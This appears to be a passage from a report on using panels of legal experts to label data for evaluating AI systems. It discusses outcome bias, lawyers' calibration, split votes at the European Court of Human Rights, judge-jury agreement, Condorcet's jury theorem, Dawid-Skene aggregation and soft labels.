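Brennan and colleagues' reviewers found negligence more often in cases of death than in cases of mild injury, perhaps partly because they knew the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested for this effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They took 21 cases of injury under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care, and none of them saw both versions of a case.

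The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The care was identical in both versions, so these reviewers were judging it partly by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. In a related error, hindsight bias, people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. Either bias could make a whole panel too harsh.

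The law often forbids judging a decision by its outcome. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that people who investigate a military strike must consider only the information available when the commander decided. A panel reviewing such a strike should therefore not know how many civilians died. Similarly, compliance officers who review an old transaction should not know whether the police later arrested the customer.

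Hiding the outcome altogether won't work if it is part of what the panel must decide. A negligence claim requires an injury, and reviewers can't say whether the doctor caused it unless they know what it was. The panel can instead work in two stages. Members first read the file up to the moment of the decision and record whether the care was acceptable. They then learn the outcome and judge causation, but can't change their first answer.

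Even an arbitrary number can influence experts. After the 299 judges had voted on the conviction, the researchers asked most of them to propose a prison sentence, using a randomly chosen example of 10, 25 or 40 years to explain the task. Judges who saw a higher number tended to propose longer sentences. The effect was modest, with each additional 15 years in the example raising the median sentence by 3.5 years in one analysis. But a tester who shows panel members an AI system's probability before asking for theirs risks the same effect, which would make the panel seem to confirm the system's estimate.

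Personal details such as the general's nationality and remorse are harder to handle. Removing them keeps irrelevant sympathies from swaying the panel, but details that look irrelevant can matter legally, as the commenter's profile did in some of the German hate speech cases. If the tester is unsure about a detail, they can give it to only half the panel. A large difference between the halves would show that the detail affects the experts' judgments, and a lawyer could then say whether it should.

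### How well lawyers predict results

A tester who wants a panel's label to forecast what a court would do may ask each member for a probability. Such probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events that lawyers call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tested the calibration of 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial. Each lawyer stated the minimum result they hoped to achieve and their chance of achieving it. Once the cases had ended, the researchers compared the forecasts with the results.

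The lawyers were overconfident and reached their goals less often than they had predicted. Those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. The researchers asked some lawyers to list reasons they might fail, hoping to make them more realistic, but this didn't help.

These lawyers had advantages over a panel member. They knew their files well, could influence the result through their own work, and eventually found out whether they had succeeded. Experience did not help even under these conditions, so a tester should not assume that lawyers' probabilities are accurate just because the lawyers are senior.

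However, the lawyers were predicting their own success. They had chosen the goals themselves, so an ambitious lawyer could look overconfident without having misread the law. They also had clients to reassure and a side to believe in, so a neutral panel member might be less overconfident. Many of the goals would also have depended on what the other side would pay or how a witness would perform, which a panel that receives agreed facts doesn't have to predict. The study is therefore good evidence that lawyers can be poorly calibrated, but weak evidence about how far, or in which direction, a neutral panel would err.

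The 299 judges provide some evidence about neutral experts. After deciding the appeal, they estimated what proportion of their colleagues had decided it the same way. The national averages ranged from 64% in the United States to 76% in France, and come to about 69% when weighted by the number of judges from each country. With 81% of judges on one side and 19% on the other, the average judge actually agreed with this share of the group:

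0.81 × 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.69

This is a very close match, but an average can hide large errors. Judges in the majority should have answered 81% and those in the minority 19%, but the average would have been the same if everyone had answered 69%. If the judges were thinking only of colleagues in their own country, some national groups' estimates were far off. In Argentina, where 94% upheld the conviction, judges agreed on average with nearly 90% of their compatriots but expected to agree with only 71%.

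A tester could ask every panel member whether the other members share their opinion. The answers could be checked against the other members' votes even if no court ever rules on the case, whereas a forecast of a verdict can't be checked without a ruling. The test would show whether lawyers know which of their opinions their colleagues share, but not whether a court would share them.

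## Courts that decide by vote, and cases decided twice

A court with several judges is also a panel of experts judging the same case, and some courts publish how their judges voted. These votes seem a natural benchmark for a hired panel because the judges have the power to decide the case and work from a full case file. But judges discuss a case before they vote, whereas members of a labelling panel usually work alone.

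### The votes in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the judges' votes from about 11,000 cases decided between 2001 and 2019 and trained models on them. One case can involve several alleged violations, so they counted each article of the Convention at issue in a case separately. The judges split on 1,207 of the 17,604 case-article pairs, about 7%.

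The number of judges depends on the kind of case. A Committee of three takes cases that well-established case law already covers. Under Article 28 of the Convention, it can act only unanimously. A Chamber of seven decides by majority. The Grand Chamber of 17 hears exceptional cases, either when a Chamber hands one over before giving judgment or when a party asks for a rehearing afterwards. The judge elected for the accused state sits in both the Chamber and the Grand Chamber.

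About 60% of the Chamber's split votes had a single dissenter. To measure how divided a vote was, Xu and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and rises as the two sides become more equal:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of judges on side i. The last column of the table gives the share of all pairs of judges that voted the same way.

| Chamber vote | Entropy | Pairs of judges who agree |
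|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 to 1 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 5 to 2 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 4 to 3 | 0.68 | 43% |

A lone dissent may reflect who the judge is more than any doubt about the law. Xu and colleagues note that when the Court finds a violation, the accused state's own judge dissents more often than other judges. Bruinsma (2008), in *The Room at the Top*, analysed 106 Grand Chamber judgments and also found that judges favoured their home countries. The effect was stronger among ad hoc judges, whom a state appoints for a single case, than among elected ones.

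Yet a lone dissenter can turn out to have the better argument. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a case about an employer's monitoring of a worker's private messages, a Chamber found no violation by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber reheard the case and found a violation by eleven votes to six. A tester who discarded the single dissent as noise would have lost the only sign that the law was about to change.

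### When the judges disagree more

Xu and colleagues tested whether certain features of a case went with more divided votes.

| Feature | Mean entropy without it | Mean entropy with it | p-value implied by the t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a high democracy score | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.00002 |
| Vulnerable applicant | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| "Key case" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Grand Chamber | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

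These averages must cover only split votes, because 93% of votes were unanimous and the mean over all votes could not exceed about 0.05. The table therefore shows how deeply the judges were divided in those votes, but not how often votes were split.

The published p-values for vulnerable applicants and key cases are lower, at 0.006 and 0.002, but they don't match the published t-values of 1.89 and 2.46. The association with vulnerability is the largest in the table, but this mismatch makes it weaker evidence than it appears. It also rests only on cases under Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A plausible explanation for the association is that the Court adapts its standards for vulnerable people but has never defined who they are.

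The association with democracy is clear but small, about what one would see if one in six 6-to-1 votes became 5 to 2. Xu and colleagues draw on a theory that the Court demands less of states with a high reputation, partly to protect its own standing. But in practice their measure separates eastern and central Europe from the rest of the continent, and the two groups of states may bring different legal questions to the Court. The judges may also differ. Bruinsma found that those from the newer member states of central and eastern Europe wrote significantly fewer separate opinions. An accused state's own judge always sits, so every case against one of those states includes at least one such judge, and that alone might produce slightly fewer dissents.

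Judges disagreed less in key cases, although Xu and colleagues had expected more disagreement because these cases often raise new and complex questions. The Court selects key cases each year, after judgment. Legal experts suggested to the researchers that it prefers cases on which the judges agreed, because a controversial judgment would invite further litigation. If so, the low disagreement comes from the selection and does not show that judges readily agree on new questions.

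### Why a 7% split rate does not mean 93% certainty

The 93% figure is the share of votes without a recorded dissent, averaged over routine and difficult cases, so it does not mean that the law is 93% certain. If every bench had seven judges, and each judge dissented independently and equally often in every case, a split rate of 7% would mean that each judge dissented about 1% of the time. About 97% of split votes would then have a single dissenter. The actual share is around 60%, so dissents cluster in particular cases. There is probably little doubt about the answer in most cases and a great deal in a few.

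The mix of cases also keeps the split rate low. Committees handle questions that the Court has already settled, and many complaints repeat earlier ones. If the Court received twice as many routine complaints next year, its split rate would fall, but the difficult questions would be no less uncertain.

Judges also deliberate. Seven judges might start out divided five to two. One of the two hears an argument they had missed and changes their mind. The other is still unconvinced but thinks the point too minor to fight over, and joins the majority. Only the first judge was persuaded, but the published vote is seven to zero and doesn't show the second judge's disagreement.

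A judge who disagrees might stay silent to keep influence with colleagues. Judges of the same Section, the group from which a Chamber is drawn, meet every week, and a habitual dissenter may find it harder to win the others over when it matters. Extra work is probably not the main deterrent, because the Court's rules let a judge add a bare statement of dissent without writing an opinion. According to Bruinsma, small Chambers also deliberate too little because of the caseload. This could hide disagreement, since judges who barely discuss a case may just accept the draft in front of them.

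Judges on the Court can let a result stand without agreeing with it. *The Five-Judge Panel of the Grand Chamber* (Krenc, 2025) describes the five judges who decide whether the Grand Chamber will rehear a case. Some of them may think the Chamber reached the wrong outcome and still prefer to refuse a rehearing, for example because another pending case is better suited to deciding the issue. The Court publishes neither their reasons nor their votes.

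The 299 judges who decided the war crimes appeal in Spamann and colleagues' experiment voted alone, without these influences, and 81% upheld the conviction. A bench of seven drawn from that group, voting without discussion, would have been unanimous only about 23% of the time. The appeal was chosen to be hard, so it isn't fair to compare this figure with Strasbourg's whole docket. Still, it suggests how much the judges on a court could disagree about a difficult question before they deliberate.

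A tester should therefore not expect a hired panel to match the Court's 93%. Korre and colleagues' annotators disagreed on nearly half the tweets when applying Greek law, but they worked alone on material with few settled answers, and their disagreement is visible because nothing in the procedure encouraged them to resolve it.

### When the Grand Chamber hears a case again

Agreement between two separate decisions in the same case is a stricter test than agreement among judges on one bench. The European Court of Human Rights offers few such pairs because it rarely agrees to rehear a case. Krenc says it accepts about 5% of rehearing requests, and that it accepted three cases in 2024. On 15 June 2026, the five judges who decide these requests rejected all six before them, according to the court's *Referral requests* (2026).

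The accepted cases are also far from typical. Mowbray (2008), in *Reflections on the European Court of Human Rights' "Constitutional" Mission*, reports that between 2002 and 2005 individuals made 260 requests for rehearing, of which 4.5% succeeded, and states made 192, of which 17% succeeded. That is about 12 rehearings for individuals and 33 for states. A state usually asks because it has lost, so most of these rehearings probably followed a finding of violation that the state disputed.

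It is hard to establish how often the Grand Chamber then departs from the Chamber. The fair-trial cases that Steging and Zbiegień studied don't show this, because the two formations heard different cases. The gap between their violation rates was much the same from 2015 onwards as before, with violations in 70% of Chamber cases and 47% of Grand Chamber cases. But some Grand Chamber cases come straight from a Chamber that has not given judgment in them, so there is no earlier decision to overturn.

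Even a complete count of reversals would need careful reading, because it would include both disagreements about the law and cases decided on procedural grounds. The Grand Chamber and the Chamber disagreed about the law in *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), where, as Mowbray explains, the Grand Chamber held that the Chamber had wrongly given environmental rights a special status. In *Grosam v. Czech Republic*, the Grand Chamber sided with the Chamber's minority and rejected the complaint because its main argument had come too late. The applicant had raised that argument only after the Chamber itself asked about it, Verfassungsblog (2023) reported. The Grand Chamber therefore never decided whether the tribunal in question had been fair.

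The two decisions are not independent either. The Chamber's president and the accused state's judge both sit again, and Mowbray objects that they have to reconsider their own judgment. Jean-Paul Costa, who later became the Court's president, wrote that much depends on each judge's "degree of stubbornness". The Grand Chamber also knows what the Chamber decided and why. *One Can Always Do Better* (2017) concludes that Grand Chamber rehearings mix a fresh look at the whole case with an appeal against the earlier judgment. A tester who wants to know whether two panels would agree should not show the second panel the first one's answer.

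There is a much larger count for France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) covers 86,464 of its rulings from 2016 to 2025. The court overturned the lower decision at least in part in 32.5% of these rulings, and in full in only about 13%. The rate of full or partial reversal was similar across the court's five civil, commercial and social chambers, at 31% to 36%. But losing parties appeal when they see a weakness, so lower courts as a whole get the law wrong much less often than this. The figure is more useful as a warning about how often judgments are overturned when someone thinks they are worth challenging.

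### Judge and jury at the same trial

American criminal trials come closer to providing two independent judgments on the same evidence. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges who had presided over jury trials in the 1950s how they would have decided without a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges in the newer study answered before they heard the verdict.

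| | Kalven and Zeisel (3,576 trials) | Eisenberg and colleagues (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Agreement on "acquit" | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Both studies counted each hung jury, one that could not agree on a verdict, as half a conviction and half an acquittal. The last two rows are calculated from the percentages above them. The kappas are no higher than the average for Korre and colleagues' annotators under Italian and British law, although judge and jury had heard both sides at the same trial.

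The judge was harsher than the jury in 86% of disagreements in the 1950s trials and in 76% in the newer ones. As a forecast of the verdict, the judge's answer would have been wrong more than a fifth of the time and would have predicted too many convictions. This gives reason to doubt that a panel of lawyers could reliably forecast verdicts from a summary.

To find out why judges and juries disagreed, Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. Judge and jury agreed in 70% of trials where the judge rated the evidence 3 to 5, compared with 86% where the judge thought it strong. At a rating of 4, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. The complexity of the law or the evidence explained little of the disagreement. They conclude that judges need less proof to convict than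 juries do.

That conclusion fits the votes, but it is hard to reconcile with what judges and jurors say about proof. In an earlier survey that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, 106 judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at a probability of 89% on average, while 25 jurors put it at 79%. On those figures, juries should convict more often than judges. However, the sample of jurors was tiny, and people may not apply the number they state. Kalven and Zeisel proposed another explanation, which Farrell and Givelber re-examine in *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010). When the evidence is close, jurors may feel free to act on values outside the law, so an acquittal out of sympathy for the defendant could look like a demand for stronger proof.

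Members of a hired panel may also disagree only about how much proof is enough, so a tester should ask them to rate the strength of the evidence separately from the final label.

Agreement also varied widely by location. Judge and jury agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that different cases may reach trial in each place. If Bronx juries have a reputation for leniency, for instance, prosecutors and defendants will consider that when they bargain over a guilty plea.

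Like a court's vote, a jury's verdict hides disagreement, because jurors talk until they agree or give up. Researchers can recover some of that disagreement by asking jurors privately. The questionnaires in the newer study covered first and final votes, and *A Jury of One* examines jurors' own preferred verdicts, how deliberation changes their opinions, and the position of jurors who disagree with the majority.

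### Authority, argument and the cases that never arrive

A court's decision has legal authority that a hired panel's label lacks. A Grand Chamber judgment binds the state concerned, and once the Grand Chamber agrees to rehear a case, the Chamber's earlier judgment has no legal effect. This authority makes court decisions sufficient ground truth for a tester who wants to forecast what courts do, but as Hart pointed out, a final judgment can still be wrong in law.

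Courts also hear opposing sides argue, and each side has a reason to find the flaws in the other's case. The experts for *AIReg-Bench* heard no such arguments. A tester could commission a short brief for each side, as Spamann and Klöhn did for their judges. This would cost more per case but reduce the risk that a whole panel overlooks the same argument.

Recorded votes can help test a panel before it labels anything new. The tester could give the panel old Strasbourg cases with the names removed, half of them unanimous and half closely divided, and check whether the panel splits where the judges did. Specialists may recognise famous cases, so obscure ones would be better.

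Such a test covers only the kinds of disputes that people take to court. Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must normally have tried every remedy in their own country, which takes money, persistence and a belief that the law was broken. No judge voted on most of the unconstitutional searches that Gould and Mastrofski counted.

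## Combining opinions by majority vote, adjudication or vote share

A court has rules for turning its judges' votes into one judgment, but a tester who hires a panel has to choose the rules, and the choice can change a case's label even if no member changes their mind. The tester can take the majority's answer, give more weight to members who seem more reliable, have someone resolve the disagreement, or record the share of members who gave each answer.

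### Majority vote

The main mathematical argument for taking the majority label is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. The theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one. A larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is then more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 100% as the group grows.

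Take three lawyers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 83.7% for five lawyers and 92.2% for eleven. But if each lawyer were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35% of the time, so the tester would do better to ask just one.

The lawyers also need to be about equally good. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time sits with two generalists who are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, and the tester should have asked the specialist alone. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports that the best rule for independent voters weights each one according to their competence. The standard weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 2.2 for the specialist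 and 0.4 for each generalist, so the specialist outvotes the two generalists combined. But a tester who has no verdicts rarely knows how often each expert is right.

### Shared blind spots

Secret ballots stop the lawyers from influencing one another, but they don't guarantee independent votes, because the lawyers can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the common causes that can make votes dependent. Members of a legal panel read the same file and may have learned the law from the same textbook. If either misleads one member, it will probably mislead others too.

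Suppose legal training leads lawyers toward the right answer in five sixths of cases, where each lawyer is right 80% of the time, and toward the wrong answer in the rest, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each lawyer is still right 70% of the time overall, but enlarging the panel improves its accuracy much less than it would if each lawyer had a 70% chance of being right in every case.

| Panel members | Majority right, independent lawyers | Majority right, shared blind spot |
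|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 83.3% |

A very large panel gets nearly all of the ordinary cases right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy can't rise above five sixths. Hiring more lawyers with the same training won't help with the misleading cases, but hiring some with different training might.

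Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a tension between the two main assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, that voters are competent and that they are independent. The lawyers are competent on average across all cases, but their mistakes coincide. Within the misleading cases alone, their mistakes may be independent, but they are wrong more often than right. Real panels seldom satisfy both assumptions.

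### If there is no correct answer

Condorcet's theorem also requires that a correct answer exist before anyone votes. The case of the trader who bought shares on a chat-group rumour may not have one if the statute leaves it open, as Hart would probably say it does. If so, a lawyer can't be "right 70% of the time" about such cases, and the 78.4% figure is meaningless too.

Edelman (2002), in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, keeps the theorem's mathematics without assuming an objective answer. In his "polling model", the "right" answer is the one that most of a large population would give, and the panel is a random sample from that population. If 70% of all qualified lawyers would call the trade unlawful, a random panel of three will have a majority for "unlawful" 78.4% of the time. That percentage is the chance that the panel matches the profession's majority opinion,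 not the chance that it is correct about the law.

The polling model requires a random sample, and six prosecutors from one office are not a random sample. A small panel is also unreliable when opinion is closely divided. If the profession is split 52 to 48, a panel of five will match the majority view only 54% of the time.

*The Condorcet Jury Theorem and Judicial Decisionmaking*, a reply to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, argues that the theorem has little if any role where judges deliberate and expect their decisions to become precedents. The theorem suits trial courts better, because courts that set no precedent are more likely to take their answers from existing legal texts, and one can sensibly call such answers accurate. A hired panel also sets no precedent, so this argument supports applying the theorem to panels, at least where the texts are clear.

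### Voting on the whole case or on each element

Even a simple majority vote can give two different answers. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) illustrate this with a claim for breach of contract, which succeeds only if there was a valid contract and a party broke it. Three judges might see the case like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Should the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
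| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim fails if the judges vote on the outcome but succeeds if they vote on each issue and combine the answers. Kornhauser and Sager named this the doctrinal paradox. In earlier work, they argued that neither method is always better and that, when the problem arises, a court should decide openly which to use.

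A panel that applies an offence with several elements, such as the German incitement offence, faces the same choice. Suppose three lawyers are each right 70% of the time about each of two elements, independently. If both elements are present, voting on the elements gives the correct label 61% of the time and voting on the whole case only 49%. If only one is present, the conduct is lawful, and voting on the elements is right 83% of the time and voting on the whole case 89%. Voting on the elements catches more violations but also produces more false alarms.

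This calculation assumes that each lawyer reaches a conclusion by combining the two elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out that the better method depends on what the voters are good at. An experienced prosecutor who recognises incitement on sight but explains it badly should probably vote on the whole case.

### Weighting experts by their estimated reliability

A tester who doesn't know how accurate each expert is can estimate it from the experts' answers. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which they designed for patient records with no known true answer. Their model assumes that every case has a hidden true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. For a legal panel, these would be the chance of missing a violation and the chance of calling lawful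 conduct unlawful. The model also assumes that, given the true label, the raters err independently.

The estimation goes in a circle:

1. Guess the label of each case, for example from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how common violations are and how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a violation.
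4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A numerical example from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, shows how step 3 can overrule a majority. In legal terms, suppose 20% of cases are unlawful, and three lawyers vote as follows:

| | Vote | Chance of this vote if unlawful | Chance of this vote if lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | Unlawful | 0.75 | 0.40 |
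| Lawyer B | Unlawful | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Lawyer C | Lawful | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each column by how common that kind of case is gives:

unlawful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

lawful: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Although two of the three lawyers voted "unlawful", the probability that the conduct was unlawful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, because lawyers A and B raise many false alarms and lawyer C rarely misses a violation.

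The method needs at least three raters. As Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, three raters who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate two error rates for each rater and the overall rate of violations. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

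The Dawid and Skene model can work well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three raters per item, in which the model recovered the true label 88.7% of the time and majority voting 85.4%. When the raters' error rates depended on the true label, the figures were 88.1% for the model and 79.4% for majority voting. The second situation is closer to legal work, where a cautious compliance officer may miss few violations but flag many innocent payments. However, every simulated item had a true label, and it is doubtful whether a borderline legal case has one.

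Some cases are also harder than others, so a lawyer who mainly reviews hard ones may look worse than a colleague who doesn't. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each case an easiness β. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). For a rater with an ability of 1, it is 88% if the easiness is 2 and 50% if it is 0. But in GLAD, every case has one correct answer, even if every rater is guessing.

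### How a correct minority can look like error

Suppose a court has recently ruled that a certain kind of trade is unlawful. Lawyer C has read the ruling, but lawyers A and B still follow an old textbook. They review 100 trades:

| Votes | Trades | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| All three vote "lawful" | 60 | Lawful |
| All three vote "unlawful" | 20 | Unlawful |
| Only C votes "unlawful" | 20 | Unlawful |

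The Dawid and Skene method starts from the majority vote, so it counts the 20 disputed trades as lawful. A and B then appear to have made no mistakes, and C appears to have wrongly flagged 20 of 80 lawful trades. Recalculating the labels with these error rates changes nothing, so the procedure stops. In fact, C was right every time, and A and B each missed half of the 40 violations.

The problem comes from assuming that mistakes are independent. If A and B had each missed half the violations independently, one would often have caught a violation that the other missed, but this never happened. False alarms by C therefore fit the votes much better. More cases of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

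Walter and Irwig estimated the error rates of three radiologists who had read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. Their model suggested that one radiologist missed 36% of the abnormal X-rays and the other two about 25% each. They point out that the first radiologist might have been less accurate or might have used different diagnostic criteria, and that the results would also fit shared errors by the other two.

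A model of this kind would probably also have given the least weight to the criminal law candidate on Korre and colleagues' panel, who agreed least with the other two members.

A tester can partly guard against this by including cases that recent rulings have clearly settled and using them to estimate each member's error rates. The tester can also check whether one member's dissents are concentrated in a particular kind of case. Twenty dissents about the same type of trade probably come from a different view of the law, whereas careless mistakes would be scattered across different types. If most of the panel is unreliable, though, the answers alone can't reveal it. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) found in simulations that a related method estimated raters' errors less accurately when unreliable raters outnumbered reliable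 ones.

### A senior expert breaks the tie

In legal annotation, a small group commonly labels the same text, and a more expert annotator then resolves their disagreements. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, call this a widely accepted way to produce a gold standard, though they chose not to use it.

Suppose two junior lawyers, each right 70% of the time, label every case independently, and a senior lawyer decides the cases on which they disagree. They will both be right in 49% of cases and disagree in 42%. If the senior lawyer is right in 80% of those disputes, the final label is correct 82.6% of the time:

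0.49 + 0.42 × 0.80 = 0.826

If the senior lawyer is right in 70% of disputes, adjudication gives the right answer in 78.4% of cases, the same as a majority vote of three equals. If the senior lawyer is right in only 50% of disputes, accuracy falls to 70%, no better than asking one junior lawyer. The disputed cases are likely to be the hard ones, and an expert's overall record may overstate how well they handle them. The senior lawyer also never sees the 9% of cases on which both juniors are wrong.

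Treating the senior expert's answers as the truth also makes other people look less accurate than they are, as Walter and Irwig warn about senior clinicians. If a senior and a junior lawyer are each right 90% of the time, independently, they will agree in 82% of cases. A tester who scores the junior against the senior will record an error rate of 18%, when the true rate is 10%.

A tie-break settles a dispute within one panel, but another panel might still disagree. In the Harvard study of hospital records, a supervising physician settled disputes about injuries, yet a second review reached a different result from the first on 34 of 318 records.

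### Members discuss the case and vote again

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes deliberation as the sharing of sources. A panel member who has read a relevant ruling tells the others about it, and everyone then judges the case with more information. The entry suggests this usually improves judgment, but notes that members may also share misleading evidence, follow a bad opinion leader or fall into a cascade, in which each agrees because the others did. Members who reason alike and know the same things have little to gain from deliberating.

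If that account is right, discussion should help most when one lawyer has missed a document, doesn't know about a recent decision or has misread the question, and least when everyone already knows the arguments but weighs them differently. The experts who disagreed about how many civilian deaths a military target could justify would probably not have converged after hearing one another's numbers, and if they had, it might only mean that some had deferred to the others.

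Zanoli and colleagues describe a dispute that discussion did resolve, though it was about what a label should mean rather than who had read a judgment correctly. Nine experienced Italian lawyers had to mark the sections of 50 court judgments, such as the judge's reasoning and the final decision. Italian judges often give their decision partway through the reasoning, and the labelling scheme did not cover this. Over three meetings, the lawyers revised the scheme and agreed that a passage of reasoning could contain a decision.

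Agreement reached this way may not extend beyond the people who reached it. Zanoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2022) in which pairs of annotators wrote guidelines together. Agreement improved within each pair but was much lower between annotators from different pairs. A legal panel might likewise, through discussion, settle on a meaning of "public" information that another panel would not share.

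Deference to a senior colleague can also cancel the benefit of having several members. In a model by the statistician Philip Boland and colleagues, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each member copies an opinion leader's vote with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose each of five panel members, including the leader, would be right 70% of the time alone. If the other four each copy the leader 40% of the time, the majority is right 74.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% if all five vote independently.

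A bigger panel wouldn't solve this. If members copy their leader more than about 29% of the time, a very large panel is wrong whenever the leader is, so it is right only 70% of the time. The 29% threshold comes from the formula 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each member's own chance of being right.

A tester can check whether members are learning from the discussion or merely deferring to the senior member by collecting private votes and reasons beforehand, having the senior member speak last, and then collecting a second private vote. If a member changes their vote and cites a ruling they had overlooked, anyone can check that reason. A change that always follows the senior member's opinion, without a new reason, looks much more like deference. The first votes are the better measure of independent agreement, even if the second votes are more accurate.

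### The vote share as a soft label

Instead of settling a disagreement, the tester can report the vote share, which is the number of "unlawful" votes divided by the number of members. A three-to-two vote for "unlawful" becomes a soft label of 0.6. Unlike a majority label, the vote share distinguishes a narrow majority from a unanimous panel, but it doesn't record the members' reasons or who dissented.

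With three members, the vote share can take only four values: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. It is also a very noisy estimate of what lawyers in general think. If the profession is evenly divided on a case, three randomly chosen lawyers will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the soft label will then be 0 or 1 even though the true share is 0.5. The tester would need 84 lawyers to estimate a true share of 70% with a standard error of five percentage points.

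Much of the research on soft labels has used more raters than legal panels have. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets of images and short texts, with averages of about 7, 50 and 100 raters per item. *AIReg-Bench* had only three per document. Vote shares from panels of three may not work as well.

### Why a panel should give probabilities as well as votes

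A vote does not show how sure the voter was. If all five members of a panel think the conduct is 60% likely to be unlawful, they would vote 5–0 that it is. If three members are certain that it is unlawful and two are certain that it is not, they would vote 3–2, even though the average estimate is 60% on both panels.

| | Five members at 60% | Three certain it is unlawful, two certain it is not |
|---|---|---|
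| Majority label | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Vote share | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the probabilities | 0 | 0.49 |

Both panels have the same majority label and the same average probability, and the vote share makes the hesitant panel look certain. Only the full set of answers shows that the hesitant panel's members share a doubt while the divided panel's members disagree with each other. The hesitant members might all want to see the same missing document, which could settle the matter. For the divided panel, someone needs to find out what the members disagree about.

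Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, give a starker version of the problem: if every rater is 51% sure of one answer, the votes will be unanimous. Their alternative is to ask each rater for probabilities and average them. For M members, the two soft labels are:

from votes: (number voting "unlawful") / M

from probabilities: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

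Collins and colleagues tested this on small, blurry photographs of objects such as trucks and frogs. Probabilities from about six people per image produced labels broadly similar to those from about 51 people's votes, although giving a probability took considerably longer than voting. This is encouraging for legal panels, where experts are scarce, but lawyers' probabilities that conduct is unlawful may be less reliable than laypeople's probabilities about what a blurry photograph shows.

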